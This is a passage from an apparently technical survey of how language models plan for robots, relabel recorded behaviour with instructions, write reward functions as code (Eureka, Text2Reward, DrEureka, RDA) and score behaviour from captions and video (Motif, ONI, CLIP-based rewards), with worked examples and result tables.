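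Google released a successor, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model processes continuous video, plans the next step while the robot is still moving and can retry a failed step without restarting the task. It also reports that the model directed robots better than the previous version, ER 1.6, whether the robot was controlled by a real VLA, a simulated one or a person working remotely. The test with a human operator is useful because it largely removes the VLA's mistakes from the comparison.

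Google has disclosed much less than Shi and colleagues about how it made training labels for the upper level. The model's official summary, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), mentions only the data for Gemini 3.5 and additional datasets of "embodied reasoning tasks". It also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

A planner that sees only recent images can lose track of its progress, since a kitchen may look similar before and after a step. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the planner a running summary of completed steps, the current state and what it intends to do next. In two simulators and on a low-cost real robot, the summary raised the average success rate for each stage and made the robot less likely to confuse stages. The summary did not solve the problem of actions that depend on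 careful contact, such as pressing a button, where images may not show whether the action worked.

### Calling motor skills without a VLA

A capable enough planner might not need a VLA beneath it. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) tested this idea on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. GPT-6 Astra directs the robot by calling five ready-made skills: navigating, picking up, placing, opening a drawer and picking something out of a drawer. The model chooses what to pick up by selecting the object in the camera image, and where to put it down by selecting a point in space. Each skill retries on its own after small errors, then reports the outcome to the model, which decides what to do next.

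The robot first explores the kitchen, recording video, depth images and laser scans from viewpoints that GPT-6 Astra chooses. The model uses these recordings to build a simulated copy of the room. The copy and the stored images serve as a memory of things out of view.

Huh and colleagues demonstrated two tasks in a kitchen that was new to the robot. In one, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away milk and juice cartons, which took repeated trips across the room. In the other, a person said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine was out of sight, so the model used its stored images to find the right drawer. The robot opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and then threw away a carton, which the person had also asked it to do.

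As in Inner Monologue, the planner has a fixed set of skills and receives text about what happened after each one. The main advances are that it perceives the scene directly and remembers the room. *HumanCLAW* (2026) uses a similar loop for a simulated human body, with a VLM choosing one skill at a time based on the current image and a written history of its decisions and their results.

HomeBody shows that a frontier model can complete such tasks without a VLA, but Huh and colleagues report no success rate or number of attempts for the two tasks, and they do not compare the system with a VLA on the same robot. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 points out in *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) that the robot did not have to search through clutter, that the videos are heavily sped up, and that the tasks took a long time. GPT-6 Astra is also slow when it issues motion targets itself,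 as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had it do in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. It then has to choose every movement, and Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it pauses for seconds at a time between movements. Ready-made skills reduce the number of pauses because the model has to choose what to do next only when a skill ends.

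## Labelling recorded behaviour with instructions

A planner that issues commands as ordinary sentences needs a policy that can follow them, and such a policy learns mostly from recordings paired with instructions. Many recordings have no instruction, or have one that the agent failed to carry out. Hindsight relabelling turns these recordings into training data by giving each one an instruction that correctly describes what the agent achieved, even if that was not its assigned goal.

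The idea predates its use with language models. In 2017, *Hindsight Experience Replay* relabelled failed attempts with the outcomes they had reached. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* that this is straightforward when the outcome can itself serve as the goal, as with the final position of a block. When goals are sentences, someone has to work out which sentence the behaviour satisfied.

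### One failed attempt at a pickaxe

Suppose a Crafter agent has the goal "make wood pickaxe". It collects enough wood by step 40 and places a table at step 60, which uses up the wood. It then keeps trying to make the pickaxe, without effect, until a zombie kills it at step 90. The recording contains 90 steps of images and actions, the goal, and a reward of zero.

A labeller lists what the agent achieved in the recording and when: "collect wood" at step 40 and "place table" at step 60. For each achievement, a program copies the recording up to that step, replaces the original goal with the achievement and sets the final reward to 1. This gives the policy a 60-step example of how to act when the goal is "place table". It still has no example of making a pickaxe, but it should reach the table more often, and from there it needs only some spare wood to make one.

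In Crafter, an ordinary program could write these labels because the game already detects its achievements. A language model can also label achievements that nobody has written a detector for.

### Nine thousand goals in a kitchen

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, built an agent called LMA3 that starts with no goals at all. It acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen with 7 pieces of furniture, 4 tools and 7 ingredients, and each episode lasts 25 actions. ChatGPT has three jobs:

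- **Relabelling:** After each episode, it reads the transcript and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, with the step at which the agent achieved each one.
- **Judging:** Under a separate prompt, it checks whether the transcript really shows each goal. The agent stores the shortest sequence of actions it has found for each goal.
- **Generating goals:** After 4,000 episodes, it starts to propose larger goals, each split into two to four that the agent has already achieved. For example, it split a meal served on a dining chair into frying a potato, roasting an apple and putting both on the chair.

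The agent replays the stored sequences one after another and then acts at random, which gives the relabeller new behaviour to describe.

LMA3 found about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes. The comparison agent had a fixed list of 69, mostly about picking up, cutting or cooking things. The 9,000 figure overstates the variety, since "grab" and "pick up" the same apple count as two goals. But some goals went well beyond the list, such as "waste food" and tidying up by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer. Much of the diversity came from the relabeller's prompt. Diversity rose when Colas and colleagues replaced the simple sample descriptions with more abstract ones, and fell sharply when they stopped asking ChatGPT to reason before answering. The goal generator added little diversity, and most of its proposals were recipes.

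Colas and colleagues also searched LMA3's stored action sequences with a perfect relabeller and found working sequences for 98% of the 69 goals. The agent's own success rate was lower because ChatGPT had sometimes left these goals out and described other things in the transcript.

People also checked ChatGPT's judgements on 100 transcripts. It accepted 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. The share of accepted labels that are false also depends on how often the relabeller wrote false descriptions, which this check didn't measure. With these error rates, 9% of accepted labels would be false if half of the descriptions were false, and about 2% if a fifth were. The true share could be higher, because the same model writes and judges the descriptions and may repeat its own mistakes.

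The kitchen is identical in every episode, so LMA3 could succeed by memorising sequences of actions. Its results therefore do not show whether such labels can teach a policy to handle new situations.

### New labels for robot demonstrations

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested this on real robots with a method called DIAL, described in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*. They had 80,000 demonstrations that operators had recorded in an office kitchen like SayCan's while following 551 standard commands. A command such as "pick apple" leaves out a lot, for instance that the apple was the one on the right. For 2,800 of the recordings, people looked at the first and last frames and wrote two descriptions of what the robot had done.

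Xiao and colleagues used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that gives images and sentences comparable embeddings. They then compared the first and last frames of every recording with 18,719 candidate sentences, some written by people and some by GPT-3. If d(l) is the similarity between the frames and sentence l, the probability of that sentence is

P(l) = exp(d(l)/α) / Σ exp(d(l′)/α)

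where the sum covers all the candidates and α controls how strongly the formula favours the closest match. The main version kept every sentence with a probability of at least 0.2, so a recording could get up to five new labels or none.

A policy trained with the added labels succeeded in 60.0% of 80 runs on instructions it had never seen, compared with 42.5% for a policy trained on the same demonstrations without those labels. On instructions that depended on position, such as picking up the can on the left, success rose from 46% to 68%. The labels helped only when they came from the images. When Xiao and colleagues instead replaced words with synonyms or had GPT-3 rewrite the instructions, success fell to 27.5% and 30.0%, respectively.

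They also varied how many labels to keep, and had people judge the accuracy of a sample.

| Labels kept | Number of labels | Accurate | Success on unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten closest sentences | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Closest sentence only | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
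| Probability of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Adding more labels did not make up for lower accuracy. Yet almost a third of the labels in the best version were wrong, so a policy can evidently learn from quite noisy labels. The last two rows differ by only three runs.

DIAL's labeller sees only the first and last frames, so it cannot describe how the robot got from one to the other. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) addresses this for navigation by having a VLM write an instruction for the whole route and then checking the instruction's meaning.

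### Relabelling failures during training

DIAL adds labels to a fixed set of demonstrations, whereas Xu and colleagues relabel a robot's failures while it is still learning. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm has the robot attempt the same instruction several times (eight in most of their simulated tests) and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same, so the robot learns nothing from them.

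In that case, a VLM watches one of the failed attempts and writes an instruction that the attempt did satisfy. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts some tape in the bowl instead, the new instruction might be "put the tape in the bowl". The VLM then scores all eight attempts against that instruction, which usually produces some differences in score to learn from. A real robot arm that began with no successes at the container task reached a 56% success rate after 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabelling.

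A further test shows that the labels have to match the behaviour. In a simulated microwave-closing task, Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among the groups and left the recordings and rewards unchanged. The success rate fell from 94% to 0%.

### Adding reasons to the recordings

Labels can also include the reasoning behind an action. The SIMA Team cut its gameplay recordings into short spans with one instruction each, and Gemini models added synthetic instructions and reasoning to those that people had written. Human gameplay contains no written reasoning or dialogue, so the team also chose a small number of high-quality examples and had Gemini Pro add both. *SIMA 2* calls the result "bridge data" because it links high-level requests to key presses. Some examples include steps with no action, which teach the agent to stay still once it has finished.

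After training, SIMA 2 could handle indirect requests. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red one and went there. It succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, but it also used a much more capable underlying model, so the labels may account for only part of the improvement.

*ARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It adds explanations to about 75,000 demonstrations from DROID, an existing collection of robot recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a detailed account of each video and picks out the important frames. For each of these frames, GPT-5.5 lists relevant facts, such as whether the gripper is open, and then writes a short paragraph. The paragraph covers the current state, why it matters, what the next action should achieve, what to avoid and whether the task is complete.

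In one example, the instruction is to put a marker in a pot. According to an early paragraph, the marker is still outside the pot and the robot has not touched it, so the gripper should approach without tipping it over. Later, when the robot is holding the marker in front of the pot, the paragraph describes the risk that the marker will hit the rim if released off-centre.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues fine-tuned two existing robot models to choose actions with these paragraphs as an extra input. The models were π0.5, a VLA, and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which predicts future images as well as actions. While the robot works, a separate VLM writes a new paragraph from the current camera images, about once a second in one of the real-robot runs. The table shows success rates on two simulated benchmarks.

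| Benchmark | π0.5 before | π0.5 after | Cosmos3 before | Cosmos3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, vague instructions | 15.2% | 45.1% | 20.6% | 44.9% |
| RoboLab-120, default instructions | 28.0% | 45.3% | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| RoboLab-120, specific instructions | 28.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% | 51.2% |
| MolmoSpaces | 17.8% | 45.0% | 39.0% | 57.6% |

The *ARC* project page reports a larger increase on a real robot, where π0.5's success rate rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. The robot had three attempts at each of 28 tasks chosen to require reasoning, such as putting everything made of wood in a bowl.

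Some of this improvement comes from the 35-billion-parameter VLM that interprets the scene for the fine-tuned models as they work, rather than from better training labels. The VLM should help most when instructions are vague, and the gains on RoboLab-120 are largest for those instructions. But π0.5 also gained 17 points with specific instructions, which leave less to interpret.

### Labels that are true but unhelpful

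A label can be true and still teach nothing. A policy that imitates relabelled recordings learns to choose action a in situation s with probability

p(a | s, g) ∝ p(a | s) × p(g | s, a)

where p(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took that action and p(g | s, a) is how often label g followed. A label such as "move around" fits almost anything the agent does, so the second factor is the same for every action and the policy learns to ignore the label. To limit this, Xu and colleagues let their VLM answer "Nothing" when the robot had not touched any object. Robots learned more slowly without that option.

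Detailed labels can be redundant too. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5 on plans and lists of objects, the part of the model that chooses actions made little use of them, probably because the image and the instruction already contained the same information. Even with *ARC*'s explanations, the model's actions at first changed little when an explanation contradicted the scene. They therefore replaced about 5% of the explanations with contradictory ones, such as an order not to grasp the target, and penalised the model on these examples when its action was too close to the demonstrator's. The penalty is max(0, m − d)², where d is the distance between the two actions and m is the smallest distance that avoids a penalty.

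### Labels that name something unseen

A labeller may also name an object that is not there, or one that the agent could not see at the time. If the label is "fetch the knife from the drawer" and the drawer is closed, the images do not show which drawer to open. Xu and colleagues reduced such errors by giving the VLM a list of the objects in the scene, and their method worked less well without the list.

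A labeller that has processed the whole video can also include later events in its description of an earlier moment. The *ARC* prompt forbids GPT-5.5 from using future frames, but GPT-5.5 also receives Gemini's account of the whole episode. Keeping later events out of the labels therefore depends on how well GPT-5.5 follows the prompt.

### Labels that did not cause the behaviour

The third problem is that annotations written after the fact are "not causally tied to the player's intent", as *SIMA 2* points out. This is true even when the label is accurate and the object is in plain view. For example, a player heading to a cave may pick up a stone on the way, and the annotation "pick up the stone" then covers a route the player chose to reach the cave. The SIMA Team also used live instructions from a second person, which avoid this problem.

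Luck causes a similar problem. Suppose a Crafter agent sleeps on open grass on 95% of nights and survives 30% of them, and sleeps in a shelter on the other 5% and always survives. Of every 100 recordings, about 28 show it surviving on the grass and 5 in the shelter. The label "survive the night" is accurate for all 33, but a policy that imitates them will sleep on the grass about 85% of the time and survive only about 40% of nights.

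Reinforcement learning can partly correct for the change of instruction. The exact correction divides the probability of each of the robot's actions under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. Over a long task, the product usually approaches zero. In Xu and colleagues' recordings, its median was about two trillionths, which would have removed nearly all of the training signal, so they used only the current step's ratio, which had a median of 0.94. This introduces some bias, but training remained stable.

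*See Less, Specify More* (2026) instead keeps the original instruction as the overall goal and adds details it left out, such as the direction of approach or the order of steps. This preserves the link between the instruction and the behaviour, but it requires recordings in which the robot did what it was told.

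## Writing reward functions as code

Labels can only improve an agent that has recordings to learn from. Reinforcement learning needs no recordings, but it works best with a dense reward, which experts find slow to write and easy to get wrong. In 2023 several groups had language models write these rewards. The model receives a description of the task and the names of the simulator's variables, such as the positions of a robot's hand and a drawer handle. It writes a short program that uses these variables to compute a reward at every step. An agent trains on that reward, and the model revises the program based on the results.

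### A reward for opening a drawer

This simple example is for a robot arm that has to open a drawer:

```
reach   = 1 / (1 + 20 * distance_from_hand_to_handle)
opening = drawer_position / 0.4
effort  = average_squared_motor_force
reward  = reach + 5 * opening - effort
```

The reach term rises from 0.1 when the hand is 45 centimetres from the handle to 1 when it arrives, so the robot earns some reward for approaching before it has moved the drawer. The opening term rises from 0 to 1 as the drawer slides out 40 centimetres. The effort term discourages violent movement. Suppose effort averages 0.2 when the robot holds the handle and 0.5 when it pulls the drawer open and keeps it open. The table shows the reward per step with two weights on the opening term.

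| Behaviour | Opening weighted 5 | Opening weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay 45 cm away with motors at rest | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hold the handle without pulling | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pull the drawer open | 5.5 | 0.6 |

With the lower weight, the effort penalty for pulling is larger than the reward for it, so the best policy is to grip the handle and never pull. Such errors are easy to miss because each term still looks sensible on its own.

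### One cycle of Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for good terms and weights. In one task, a robot arm had to open a cabinet drawer, and the task score was 1 if the drawer had moved more than 0.39 metres and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 received a one-sentence description of the task, the part of the simulator's source code that defines its variables, and general advice on writing rewards. It received no existing reward for the task.

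In Eureka, GPT-4 first writes 16 reward programs independently. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried. Eureka then trains a new agent on each working program and keeps the program whose agent gets the highest task score. It doesn't compare the agents' reward totals because each program has its own scale.

Next, Eureka writes a report on that agent's training, listing the task score and the value of every reward term at regular intervals. GPT-4 receives the report with the winning program and writes 16 new versions of the program. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they trained up to 400 agents for each task.

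In the drawer example with the low weight, the report would show the reach term near 1 and the opening term stuck near 0, while the task score alone would show only that the agent had failed. The prompt advises GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes, and to rescale one that is much larger than the rest.

A log from a humanoid learning to run shows this advice in use. The speed term grew from about 1 to 204 during training, while the posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 shrank both and added a penalty for energy use. For the same movement, the new terms would be about 2.9 and 1.1, giving posture some influence. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Across nine tasks, leaving the individual terms out of the report lowered the average score by 28.6%.

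One reward that Eureka found for opening a drawer had three terms that rewarded bringing the hand to the handle, closing the fingers around it, and opening the drawer. The last term was exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. It is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 at the success threshold. The other two never exceed 1, so an agent gains little by stopping at the handle. This reward improved on training with the task score alone by about 12 times as much as the expert-written reward did. The two rewards were negatively correlated, so Eureka's tended to be lower where the expert's was higher.

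### Comparisons with expert-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat the benchmark designers' rewards on 24 of the tasks. All agents used the same learning algorithm and settings, and the researchers ran training five times with each final reward. The settings had been tuned for the designers' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

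The search gave Eureka an advantage over the experts, because its final reward was the best of several hundred candidates, chosen by the same task score used to compare it with theirs. Its first-round rewards were worse on average than the experts'. Revising the rewards also helped, since two rounds of 16 candidates did better than a single round of 32.

Starting the search from an expert's reward also helped on every task where Ma and colleagues tried it. The success rate for pouring from a kettle rose from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the errors Booth and colleagues found in experts' rewards.

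*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's rewards without a search. The system returns error messages to GPT-4 until the reward program runs, then trains an agent on it. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better, again with settings tuned for the experts' rewards. GPT-4 had more help than in Eureka, including a hand-written summary of the environment, a list of useful functions and, in some runs, an expert's reward for a similar task. The tasks were also simpler than many of Eureka's, 20 of which required two robotic hands.

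One of the generated reward functions worked better than the expert's for training a robot to open a door, partly because it left out the final stage, in which the robot has to steady the door. The robot learned faster but finished the task slightly differently.

### Human corrections and motion optimisers

A reward function can run and train an agent well yet still reward something other than what the user asked for. Text2Reward therefore lets a person watch a video of the trained agent and describe what should change. When GPT-4 wrote a reward for making a simulated four-legged robot lie down, the robot lay the wrong way up. The user wrote that its torso should face the other way, GPT-4 revised the reward, and the next agent lay down correctly.

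In a task that involved stacking one cube on another, two rounds of corrections also raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first program was reasonable, but helped less when it was poor. Xie and colleagues gave this feedback themselves, based only on the videos and learning curves, so the test does not show how well other users would do.

Each correction in Text2Reward required training a new agent, which took between half an hour and ten hours. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this wait by replacing the learning agent with a motion optimiser. The optimiser uses a physics model to plan a short sequence of movements that maximises the reward, carries out the first one and plans again. People can therefore watch the robot respond and correct it straight away. Four successive instructions were enough to make a simulated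 four-legged robot stand up and moonwalk.

The optimiser needs rewards in a fixed form:

R = −Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot's state s and action a are from a target ψᵢ, such as a particular body height. The function nᵢ turns that difference into a penalty, and wᵢ weights that penalty. People write the terms in advance, and GPT-4 sets only the targets and weights. This makes errors less likely but rules out anything the terms cannot express, including rewards that change over time.

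GPT-4 describes the motion in words by filling in a template, then turns the description into reward code. Without the description, it often rewarded opening a drawer but left out the term for reaching the handle. The full system solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, which had to combine a few ready-made movements. The gap is partly due to how few movements Code as Policies had, but the method is designed to work without ready-made movements.

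### Moving to physical robots

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so an agent can learn movements that work only in simulation. Engineers often use domain randomisation to address this, varying properties such as friction and weight during training so that the agent learns to handle different conditions. If the properties vary over too narrow a range, the agent may fail on the real robot, and if the range is too wide, it may not learn at all.

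Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose these ranges as well as the reward in *DrEureka*. They first ran Eureka with an added instruction to make the robot's movements safe, smooth and stable. They then changed one physical property at a time and recorded the range over which the trained agent still succeeded. Given the measured ranges, GPT-4 chose which properties to vary and set narrower limits. For example, it kept to the lower half of the range for bounciness because the task did not involve bouncing.

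Ma and colleagues tested the resulting policies on a real four-legged robot that was meant to walk at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track.

| Reward | Physics varied during training | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's | Expert's ranges | 1.32 |
| Original Eureka | None | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Expert's ranges | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | Every value the first agent tolerated | 1.43 |
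| DrEureka | Random ranges within those limits | 0.98 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, chosen without those limits | 0.09 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, chosen within those limits | 1.66 |

The safety instruction apparently made the largest difference, since the robot went from not walking to 1.21 metres per second before any physics were varied. Good ranges for varying the physics added another 0.45 metres per second. Without the results of the simulator tests, GPT-4's general knowledge was almost useless for choosing those ranges, and 15 of 16 policies moved dangerously. The comparison with the expert is less informative, because the expert's policy was trained to walk at many speeds and the test used only one.

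On a robotic hand, DrEureka's policies turned a cube 4.67 radians in 20 seconds on average, compared with 3.24 for the expert's, but they also dropped it more often. DrEureka also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing expert design. The robot stayed on for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory and for more than four minutes in an outdoor run.

GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges for each task. Ma and colleagues had to try all 16 resulting policies on the real robot because simulation could not show which would work best.

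### Successors with stronger models

Later systems changed how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate reward functions in a tree so it can return to promising earlier versions. *REvolve* keeps several separate groups of reward functions and makes new ones by altering or combining good ones from the same group.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search. *REvolve* did best overall, but the others were hard to tell apart. The study then tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. One was judging each agent at the point in training when its own reward peaked, and another was summarising the feedback.

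The study also used Eureka to test how much repeated feedback helps when the number of candidates is fixed at 16. On seven of ten tasks, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds. Revision helped on three harder tasks, including opening a drawer. Ma and colleagues had found a more general benefit in 2023, and better first attempts by newer models may explain part of the difference. However, the two studies used different tasks, and the newer one did not compare language models.

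As models have grown stronger, how an agent completes a task has become a larger concern. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system, RDA, with Eureka, giving both the same model (GPT-5), instructions and computing budget. Both produced better rewards than the benchmark designers. But when the instruction was to push a package gently to a target, the humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw it there. The task score counted this as a success because the package arrived, and the reward statistics did not show how it got there.

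RDA splits the instruction into parts, such as standing behind the package and staying in contact with it. GPT-5 watches videos of each agent, scores each part and explains what went wrong. RDA chooses the best reward function using these scores instead of the task score, then revises it using the explanations. Its agents followed instructions more closely on the humanoid tasks and succeeded about as often. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, judged how closely the agents followed instructions, and it may share some of GPT-5's mistakes.

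Even with newer models, searching for a reward function still requires training agents. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version of Eureka that uses GPT-6 Astra and trains only four agents, in two rounds of two. That number matched the training budget of the other methods in the comparison, so it does not show that four agents are enough.

### Advantages and costs

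Once the program is written, training needs no further calls to the language model, which avoids the delay that slowed ELLM's training. The program also refers directly to the simulator's variables, so the reward doesn't depend on a caption that could be wrong about how far the drawer is open. People can read the code, find a bad weight and change it. However, as the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out, the end product is still a trained network. People can read the reward to see what training encouraged, but they can't tell from it what the agent will do.

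A reward function written as code mainly requires access to the right variables. A robot with only a camera cannot read a drawer's exact position, and commercial games generally do not expose their internal state. To use their method on a real arm, Yu and colleagues had to detect each object in camera images and estimate its position from depth data. Training in simulation reduces this problem because the reward needs the variables only during training. When DrEureka's robotic hand ran, it had data on its own joint angles and recent movements but not on the cube's position.

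Searching for a reward function also requires many training runs. One Eureka search took less than a day on eight data-centre graphics processors, because its simulator runs many copies of a task at once. If training an agent on each of the search's 80 candidates took ten hours, as it did for Text2Reward's slowest agents, the search would take 800 machine-hours. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this training by having a model rewrite the robot's control program after each attempt. This takes much less computation but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from extensive practice.

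Finally, Eureka needs a task score that people trust. A check that the drawer has moved 39 centimetres is much easier to write than a dense reward, but someone still has to write it, and for a task such as building a haunted house there is no simple check. Even a correct check can miss harm. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot that scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. RDA's video scores remove the need for a hand-written check, but in the same study RDA performed less consistently on the assistive and humanoid tasks. The study suggests, but does not test, that video alone may not show whether such tasks succeeded, for example when success depends on contact force. Two of its authors rated videos of these tasks, and their ratings matched the benchmark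 scores only weakly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use a model to judge many different tasks instead of writing a new program for each.

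## Scoring behaviour from captions and video

A reward model scores behaviour from a description or from camera images, so it does not need the internal variables that reward code relies on. Researchers obtain the score by asking a language model which of two events is better, measuring how closely an image matches a sentence, or asking a model whether the task is done or how far along it is.

### Preferences between events

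NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player explores randomly generated levels, fights monsters and collects items. Between 10% and 20% of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used these messages as captions.

They first recorded games by agents at different stages of training and drew half a million pairs of messages from them. For each pair, Meta's Llama 2 language model wrote down what it knew about NetHack, analysed both messages and chose the better one, or neither. They then fitted a small network r that gives each message a number, so that the probability of preferring message a to message b is

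P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The predicted probability is 50% if r(a) and r(b) are equal, and 88% if r(a) is 2 higher. Fitting adjusts the numbers until the probabilities match Llama 2's choices as closely as possible. When Llama 2 chose neither message, fitting moves their numbers closer together.

Finally, an agent trains on r by reinforcement learning. Motif ignores scores below a threshold to reduce noise. It also lowers the reward each time a message reappears in the same episode, so the agent cannot keep earning the full reward by opening one door repeatedly. Llama 2 never chooses an action, and the agent's training needs no further calls to it.

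Agents trained only on Motif's reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the game score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of this to Motif rewarding actions that are likely to lead to progress. For example, opening a door often leads to something valuable, and Motif rewards it immediately, so the algorithm does not have to learn the connection from a much later reward. Motif's agents also lived longer and killed more monsters than the agents trained on the game score, which rushed into deeper levels.

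Two tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level. Agents trained on that reward never succeeded, even with an added bonus for novelty, but Motif's agents often did. Motif's agents also completed about 30% of attempts at a harder task, finding a character called the Oracle, although mostly through behaviour nobody intended.

The game score had some influence on Motif's reward, because the agents that recorded the games had trained on it and the usual prompt included instructions for Llama 2 to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. Motif still worked well without these instructions, but not as well. Changing the prompt was an easy way to steer the agents. One prompt more than doubled the gold they collected, and another made them kill two and a half times as many monsters.

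Llama 2's reasons were not always sound. It chose a message about "a staircase up" over one about solid stone because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. Motif uses only the choice, so a bad reason does no harm if the choice is useful.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduces ONI, a system that removes the need for recorded games. ONI sends messages from the agent's current games to a language model on another machine while training continues. The language model can label at most about 0.04% of what the agent observes, so ONI has to get a lot of use from each label. The simplest version stores each message's label, helpful or not, and reuses it when the message reappears. A second version trains a classifier on these labels to score new messages, and a third ranks pairs, as Motif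 does.

The classifier version matched Motif on three of four tasks and did somewhat worse at finding the Oracle. It also did not need the billion steps of play that Motif uses to build its dataset. Ranking had no clear advantage over yes-or-no labels, perhaps because the agents saw only the early part of the game, where messages vary little. When Zheng and colleagues discarded 99% of the labels, the look-up version performed much worse, but the classifier did not.

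Motif and ONI both need captions. RL-VLM-F (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to images. A vision-language model judges which of two images better matches a task description, and a program fits a reward function to those judgements. Each reward function covers only one task, so each new task needs its own comparisons.

### Matching images to sentences

Measuring how similar a description of the scene is to the goal, as ELLM does with captions, takes less compute. Zheng and colleagues built a faster version of ELLM that compares the words in the two texts, and it did almost as well as ONI on the standard NetHack tasks. They then gave each system two opposite goals: collecting gold without killing monsters, and killing monsters without collecting gold. ELLM's two agents behaved almost identically because the goals use nearly the same words, while ONI's agents each concentrated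 on their own goal.

CLIP, which DIAL used to label robot recordings, makes the same kind of comparison between images and text. Fan and colleagues trained a Minecraft version, MineCLIP, on online videos and what the players said in them. It scores how well a short video matches a sentence such as "shear a sheep", and the score is the agent's reward. VLM-RM, which Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a ready-made CLIP model and single images. The reward is the cosine similarity between the image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It can also use a neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot", to reduce the influence of features unrelated to kneeling.

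These scores are noisy because most of an image stays the same as a task progresses. An image of a robot beside a closed drawer and one of a robot beside an open drawer both match "open the drawer" fairly well. If the two images score 0.27 and 0.29, a shadow or a small camera movement could easily change the score by more than the drawer does.

Similarity scores can also penalise useful actions. A robot that backs away to get a better grip may briefly look less like the goal image, and Liang and colleagues note in their survey that a score based on distance to the goal can count this as lost progress.

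### Asking whether the task is done

A success detector determines only whether the agent has completed the task. For SuccessVQA, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, an early vision-language model, to do this from video. The yes-or-no output can serve as a reward, but it is sparse. An estimate of progress, such as "60% complete", gives the agent more to learn from.

A model estimating progress through a video can produce 20%, 40%, 60% from the order of the frames alone, because later frames of a successful video usually show more progress. *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2025) introduced GVL, a method that shuffles the frames before asking a vision-language model to estimate progress in each one. If the estimates still rise steadily after a program puts them back in order, the model must have used what the images show.

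Researchers often test progress estimates by correlating them with elapsed time in videos of successful attempts. A correlation of 1 means that the score rises steadily from start to finish. But a score based only on elapsed time would also get a 1, and the test doesn't show how a model scores an attempt that goes wrong.

### RoboReward and its invented failures

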